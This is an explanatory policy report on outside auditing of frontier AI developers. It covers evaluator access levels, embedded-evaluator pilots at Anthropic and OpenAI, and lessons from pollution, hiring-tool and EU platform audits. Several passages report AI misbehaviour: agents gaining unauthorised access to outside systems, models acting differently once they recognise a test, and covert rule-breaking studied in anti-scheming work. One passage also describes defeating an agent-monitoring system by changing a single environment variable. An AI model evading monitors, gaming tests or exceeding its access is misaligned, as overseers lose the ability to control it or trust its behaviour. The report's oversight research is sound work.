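*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only send a model requests and see its responses. Most outside testers had only this access at the time. It leaves them to find failures largely by trial and error, and they can say little about requests nobody tried. With white-box access, they can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to bring out abilities it does not normally show. The paper also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

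*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, reports that most outside evaluators still test models through an API, the interface software developers use to send requests to a model.

The table shows how far an assessor could check a developer's claim that its model will not help anyone grow a dangerous virus. It divides white-box access into access to the model's internals and access to the company's records, because assessors can use them to answer different questions.

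| Access | What the assessor can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Whether the model refuses the requests the assessor tries | Whether it has the knowledge and would give it up to a cleverer request |
| White-box, model internals | How much the model knows once retraining has removed its refusals | Who inside the company can use a version without refusals, and whether anyone monitors them |
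| White-box, records and staff | Who has used that version, what the logs show and whether managers acted on warnings | Anything that nobody recorded or that staff conceal |

A developer can let evaluators query a version of the model that does not refuse requests. This gives them a better measure of what the model knows, and the developer does not have to hand over its weights. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, have tested such versions.

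Access to records and staff matters most for failures like those of summer 2026. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the AI agents the company uses internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Questioning Claude would not have exposed the flaw, because it was in the monitoring system rather than the model.

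Assessors can work on site at a company and still have too little access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did notice gaps in the first set of transcripts and asked for a fuller one, which would have been harder for assessors working from a fixed package of documents.

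### Time and computing power

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR ten business days of API access, with the model's written reasoning visible. METR ran a small number of its own tests in that time but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called the result a preliminary assessment, which seems right because most of the evidence came from the company under review.

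A longer test just before release would still miss some dangers, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Developers use new models internally, often long before they sell them. The additional evaluation "before deployment" demanded in the September letter to the Senate would not have prevented the break-in unless deployment includes a developer's own use.

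Finding rare failures also takes a great deal of computing power. In July, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in about one of every 23,500 test runs. If every run carried the same risk, an assessor who made 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. If each run cost $10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be $700,000, more than many nonprofits could spend on one question about one model. The true number of runs needed could be far higher or lower, because Anthropic's rate is based on six runs from only three incidents, which depended on a faulty test environment.

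Developers can let evaluators use a model for free. Fortune reports that the European Union's code of practice already calls for this when a model could pose systemic risks. But the developer then controls how much testing evaluators can do, so a contract needs to set the amount in advance or let evaluators ask for more.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessment's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model and the software around it. They want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as how managers make safety decisions, with automated checks of the parts that change daily and a new review after any serious incident.

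### What counts as passing

Two assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence if one is asked whether a risk is low and the other whether the developer has shown that it is low. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion, but judged that the evidence in the report did not establish it. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that had emerged later.

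Under the September 2026 accord, auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended" by the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more demanding approach, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Auditors then have a clear question to answer, and a company can't easily dismiss the failure of its own claim. But this approach also encourages a cautious company to claim little. Brundage and colleagues guard against that by having auditors check a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own statements. They would also let auditors choose their own measures instead of repeating the company's.

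The audit criteria also determine whom an audit protects. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supports outside assessment but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior. A narrow audit could even leave the public worse off if a company uses a clean report on one small question to deflect complaints about other problems.

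Another CDT paper from the same month notes that the industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly concern catastrophic risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). It also warns of "regulatory moats", rules that established companies can meet more easily than new competitors can.

### Four levels of assurance

An announcement that outsiders have "tested" or "audited" an AI model could refer to ten days of questions or a year of inspection. Its meaning is less clear than that of an auditor's signature on a bank's accounts, which shareholders roughly understand. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

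| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor may conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Whether a particular system has the properties claimed, provided the company's information is accurate | Yes, the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Yes, as a near-term goal |
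| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | The same with greater confidence, though serious deception remains possible | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | No |

AAL-1 is the recommended baseline for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 would extend audits from single models to whole companies. A model can pass its tests while the company guards its weights poorly or lets staff run it without monitoring, so an auditor who looks only at the model may misjudge the danger.

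The higher levels need methods that do not yet exist in usable form. To rule out deception, an auditor would need some way of knowing that the model under test is the one the company uses, and that the company has no undisclosed training run elsewhere. Until someone develops such methods, every audit of a frontier developer will depend to some extent on the company's good faith, which is a problem for critics who hope an audit can replace trust in the company. The problem is smaller for audits backed by law, since an executive who would withhold a file from a contractor may be less willing to lie to an auditor if lying is an offence.

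*Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo Research and several other organizations that assess AI systems or hope to. They know this work better than almost anyone, and they would also gain from a rule requiring more of it. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing.

### The call for embedded evaluators

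In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would embed evaluators in the company whether or not its rivals did the same. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders employee-level access too, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave general support. More than 100 researchers and practitioners replied on 18 September with an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the idea and set five conditions for taking it seriously.

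The accord does not define "independent". Under the letter's first condition, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators should be free to publish their findings and the terms they work under, and should be protected from lawsuits and loss of funding if the findings are unflattering. They should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

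The signatories come from both sides of the long-running argument about which AI risks to prioritise. Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo have warned of human extinction, while Joy Buolamwini is known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition and Arvind Narayanan for scepticism about claims of imminent catastrophe. Miranda Bogen of CDT also signed, as did the heads of several organisations that might do the evaluating, including Transluce and FAR.AI. All signed as individuals. They added that embedded evaluators should complement, not replace, wider public transparency and access for other researchers.

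On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture would struggle to meet the letter's condition about other business, since it had announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic the previous December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

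OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The pilot appears to offer much more restricted access than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

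By early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that the evaluators might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, accepts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilot plausibly meets OpenAI's obligations under the accord but says it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilot, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it. The episode nonetheless supports the critics' complaint about voluntary access, because Altman made a broad public promise, the company's contracts gave something narrower, and the evaluators could only accept or withdraw.

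### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest test of embedded evaluation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on building better AI. This matters for safety because if a developer's models improve much faster than expected, the developer has less time to test each one and outsiders have less time to react.

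Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it did not include unrestricted use of Anthropic's unreleased models.

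METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR fitted separate trends to the index scores before and after October 2025, and found that the newer trend was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate varied considerably with METR's assumptions. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the main figure to 1.4. METR said this drop might have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were close to 1.3 or 3 times the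 old one.

Its guess that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up is even less certain. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but other causes are harder to rule out, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. Progress on these may not carry over to messier work, such as choosing which research problem to pursue. Some of the coverage omitted this limit. AP (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

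Readers cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so treating the redacted material as proof of something more dramatic goes further than METR did.

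METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

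The public statement was therefore literally consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's policy.

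On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that the review prompted the change.

This case is good evidence for giving testers access to company records. Anyone scoring the company from public documents would have accepted the August report's claims, and a black-box tester could not have measured the pace of work inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which is some reassurance about bias. The case is weaker evidence that voluntary arrangements are enough, because Anthropic chose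 to open its records and could choose differently next year.

### Publication and the duty to respond

METR's agreements with Anthropic have varied a good deal, even within a few months. The next table compares three of them with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Assessment | What the evaluators had | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten business days of API access and information from the company | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
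| METR on misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four months inside the company, within agreed limits | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

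Anthropic did not use its veto in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say that the company's comments led only to minor changes and none to their conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may write a gentler first draft. Readers cannot see this. They also never learn of reviews that a company has blocked, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture.

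Evaluators' right to disclose that a company has made redactions is a modest but important protection. It lets readers tell whether a report lacks detail because the company removed it or because the investigation was limited. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive facts but not merely embarrassing ones, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Less helpfully, Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. That might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the most damaging reports, unless evaluators could announce that it had withdrawn.

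Publishing test results does not by itself oblige a company to fix anything. Bogen, who founded CDT's AI Governance Lab and previously led work on responsible AI at Meta, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. Bogen points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. If an evaluator discovers two days before a launch that a model sometimes evades its monitoring, a purely voluntary arrangement may leave the company free to delay the launch, add a warning to its documentation or decide that the evaluator is mistaken.

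Charnock and colleagues propose making one senior employee answerable for the company's response. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, with a plan and regular progress reports. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board, and the worst would go to a government body as the system matures. The accord includes only one of these steps, reporting to the board.

Companies sometimes respond to criticism without being compelled to. After criticising Anthropic's February report, METR expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. But correcting a paragraph is far easier for a company than holding back a product, so this example is weak evidence of how a company would respond if an evaluator asked for a delay. The company would then face the competitive pressure that has already led several developers to weaken their promises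 to pause.

### Trade secrets, security and scarce evaluators

Developers reasonably worry about secrets, because an evaluator with an employee's access will learn things that a competitor would pay for, some of them by accident. Other industries have found ways to manage this risk. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank, with read-only access to its systems. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar limits for AI, along with company-owned laptops and logs of what evaluators open. They also point out that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a rival.

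Such measures protect secrets while evaluators work, but not when they publish. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is serious, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help every other developer do the same. The redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. Mowshowitz suggests Congress demand the full report. A public agency with the right to read unredacted findings could check whether a company had used redactions to hide bad news, without giving its secrets to competitors. The agency would need good security and staff who can understand the findings.

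Independent testing also carries legal risks because an evaluator's notes can end up in court. A federal judge, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators therefore creates evidence that a more secretive rival does not. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessment could penalise well-intentioned companies while shielding those that refuse it. Both critics of voluntary oversight and careful developers can use this to argue for compulsory assessment.

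Outside testing can create security risks. Anthropic and Meta both traced incidents in summer 2026 to test environments that an outside firm had helped to run, and every extra organisation with access is another place for a thief to attack. Evaluators who work remotely need passwords or keys that someone could steal, and with deep enough access a thief might copy the model's weights or remove its safety controls. That risk is lower when evaluators work on the developer's premises and machines, which is an argument for embedding them instead of sending models out to them. But embedding also makes evaluators more dependent on the developer.

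The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and under the accord six companies are to engage an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. When the same few evaluators check the whole industry, they may miss the same things everywhere, and a company can plausibly say that nobody suitable was free. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. A rule that required hundreds of audits next year would probably produce many poor ones. This is a reason to begin with the largest developers and expand as people gain experience. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators in time, but offer no estimate of how long that would take. (Who should pay and accredit these evaluators is a separate dispute.)

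### When the test itself misleads

Even a well-staffed audit depends on tests that may not measure what they seem to. A model that fails for one tester might succeed for another with better tools or methods, so a poor score doesn't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. When a model solves nearly every task, the score shows only that its ability is at or above the level of the hardest tasks. Evaluators then have to build harder ones, and fast-moving developers may not give them enough time.

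METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's Anthropic assessment shows how much results can depend on method, even with excellent access. If a law made a company stop at exactly twice the old rate of progress, competent analysts could honestly disagree about whether the company had reached that threshold. The law would need to specify the method as well as the number, or let an official decide after weighing several kinds of evidence.

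A more troubling difficulty is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because test scenarios often look artificial and a model that has learned to do well on tests may respond to the signs of one. Either way, its good behaviour may not continue in ordinary use. Volkswagen deliberately exploited the same weakness in emissions testing by fitting diesel cars with software that detected a test and cut pollution only during the test.

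In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, mainly from Apollo and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tested it in situations unlike those in its training. Covert actions fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that such reasoning made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests, though exactly how much is unknown.

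White-box access can partly address the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 found patterns in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns and reran some of the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A black-box tester would have seen only the better behaviour. However, researchers may miss some of the relevant patterns, or disturb other parts of the model when they suppress them.

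Evaluators can also study what models do outside tests. A developer's logs record its own AI agents at ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI includes internal deployment for this kind of reason. But logs cover only situations that have already arisen, and a rare failure may be hard to find among millions of harmless records. Customers' conversations would add far more evidence about released products, but they contain medical worries, business plans and other things that people did not expect a stranger to read. The access that the September letter demands for embedded evaluators excludes sensitive customer data, so even an evaluator given everything else on the letter's list would see less than the company can of how a chatbot behaves with the public.

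## Whether paid auditors tell the truth

Under the September 2026 accord, each company chooses its own outside auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, so an auditor that writes a harsh report may lose a customer. Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise even if one commissioned a thorough assessment and the other a weak one. An auditor might also have helped design the controls it is judging.

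Other industries have run audits on these terms for decades, and researchers have checked how honestly the auditors reported their results. The strongest evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. The factory hires and pays the auditor. The system had safeguards on paper, including decertification for auditors caught filing false reports.

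Nobody trusted the factories' audit results. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution board to test a different arrangement over two years. Their experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old rules and made four changes at the rest, which they chose at random:

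- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

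Late in the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the back-check readings met the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that nearly 85% did. About 29% of all the auditors' readings were therefore false passes, which hid roughly two out of every three violations. The auditors often reported figures just under the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. For smoke particles, 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

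The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, so the drop was not simply due to more honest firms volunteering for the new ones. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new rules, which is strong evidence that the terms of the job shaped what auditors reported.

About six months after the final audits, factories with the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings accounted for part of it, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1%. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been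 chance.

The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when the reading was under one and a half times the limit, so factories had little reason to worry about an honest report of a small violation.

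### Which parts would work for AI

Random assignment and payment from a central pool address a conflict of interest that AI auditors share with pollution auditors. It is less clear how much either measure would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects because every factory in the new arrangement got all the changes, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped.

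They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks, and a factory could keep looking for a lenient auditor if auditors were not randomly assigned. Lawmakers who copied only the central pool should not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

Back-checks are the hardest part to copy in AI auditing. A second engineer can sample the same chimney and expect a similar reading, and some claims about AI are just as easy to recheck. If an auditor reports that a company's monitoring caught 95 of 100 planted violations, a second team can plant another 100. It can also check who has access to the model's weights, or rerun the paired requests in a test for racial bias.

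But no instrument measures the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. Even METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method. Honest auditors could therefore disagree, and a mismatch between an auditor and a back-checker would not show which had done poor work. A bonus for matching the back-checker might encourage auditors to predict the back-checker's answer instead of reporting their own.

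Gujarat also had hundreds of factories, fixed pollution limits and a regulator that could act on a bad report. The accord has six signatories and no regulator, and random assignment might mean choosing between only two or three organisations able to do the work. Each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

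Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its boilers gently on the day of the visit. An AI developer could similarly prepare for a scheduled audit, which is an argument for unannounced checks or for giving evaluators continuing access.

The experiment did not test whether an industry would pay for such a system, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. The benefits of a safer AI model have no comparable price, so a legislature would have to decide how much to spend without a similar calculation.

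### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City already requires audits of some AI tools, but for bias in hiring and promotion, which is easier to measure than loss of control. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Each year an independent auditor must test the tool for differences in outcome by race and sex. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

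The main statistic in these audits is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is their success rate divided by the men's, which is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other discrimination laws still apply, however, so publishing that figure might give evidence to someone who wanted to sue.

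In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents in autumn 2023, searching as job-seekers would for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers.

The low numbers do not necessarily mean that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different obligations. Each employer also decides for itself whether it is covered, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

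The students' sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and they could not see notices that arrive only after someone applies. Even so, *New Research*, an account by Consumer Reports, one of the organisations behind the study, reasonably concludes that job-seekers cannot be expected to find or use the documents.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the city had drafted the law said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the outcome but leaves much else about independence vague. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Many of the auditors had existing relationships with the companies they audited, and several also sold them advice.

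One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick data that "would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would not do so. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed half were women. The interviews show that the rules relied heavily on auditors' honesty, though there were only seventeen, which is too few to establish how common such practices were.

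An honest audit is also of little use if the employer hides it. In *Null Compliance*, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Only nine of the study's 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding bad results but does not prove it.

A later collection of audits was less favourable to the tools. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gathered 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Some employers were therefore willing to publish unfavourable figures. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team released its data so others could check the analysis.

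The audits were poor, though much of what made them poor was legal. In 83% of them, the auditor lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.8, depending on how the tools had treated them. Some auditors used a random-number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants, which doesn't measure how a tool treats real people. The rules also let employers pool their data, so the audit on a company's website might include little or no data on its own applicants.

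City officials missed many of the problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a review of enforcement that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city agency enforcing the law had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

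The law did some good. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, and some auditors said the law had prompted clients to look more carefully at their use of AI. But employers could declare themselves exempt, keep a bad result private, or publish it and change nothing, and an honest auditor could not have stopped them.

### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

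Auditors in the European Union have a stronger regulator to work with. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The requirement addresses critics' long-standing complaint that platforms' transparency reports were public relations because nobody outside the companies could verify them (Zornetta, 2026).

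The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing risks to society. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt a plan for making them or explain why it will not. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the act up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The September accord sets no such deadline or fine.

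Nineteen companies published the first audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Three large accounting and consulting firms, KPMG, Deloitte and EY, did almost all the work. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* notes that many of them already had relationships with the platforms. The other auditors were FTI Consulting, which audited X, and Holistic AI, which audited Wikipedia and was also one of the busiest auditors under New York's law.

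These auditors were more critical than the conflict of interest might suggest. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG staff, reports that 18 of the 19 services received a negative overall result. Most opinions on individual duties were favourable, but a service can meet most of its duties and still fail overall. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

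KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but it is also one of the main auditors. The platforms may have improved, the auditors may have become more lenient, or the results may reflect a change in the group, which grew to 23 services (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). Independent back-checks like those in Gujarat would help distinguish between these explanations.

The companies still choose their auditors. The Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on the result, bars an auditor that has recently done other work for the company on the same matters, and limits an auditor to ten years in a row. But EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that, under the Commission's detailed rules, the company itself verifies its auditor's skills and independence.

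DSA Observatory found that the first reports revealed some useful information, including the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance. A company that sets its own benchmark can pass by choosing an easy one, as it can under the accord.

X's first audit shows that a private auditor can be tough. FTI gave the company negative opinions even on matters the Commission was already investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) says this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish through their industry group. If auditors withhold their opinions whenever the regulator is investigating, their reports will leave out some of the most serious questions. Auditors do have some reason to be cautious in these cases, since they may lack evidence that the regulator has.

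X later switched from FTI, its first auditor, to another firm. A company can have innocent reasons for changing auditors, such as price, but its freedom to do so after a critical report could make the next firm more cautious about criticizing it. The Commission did not have to rely on either firm when it fined X in December 2025, because it acted on its own legal findings.

### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

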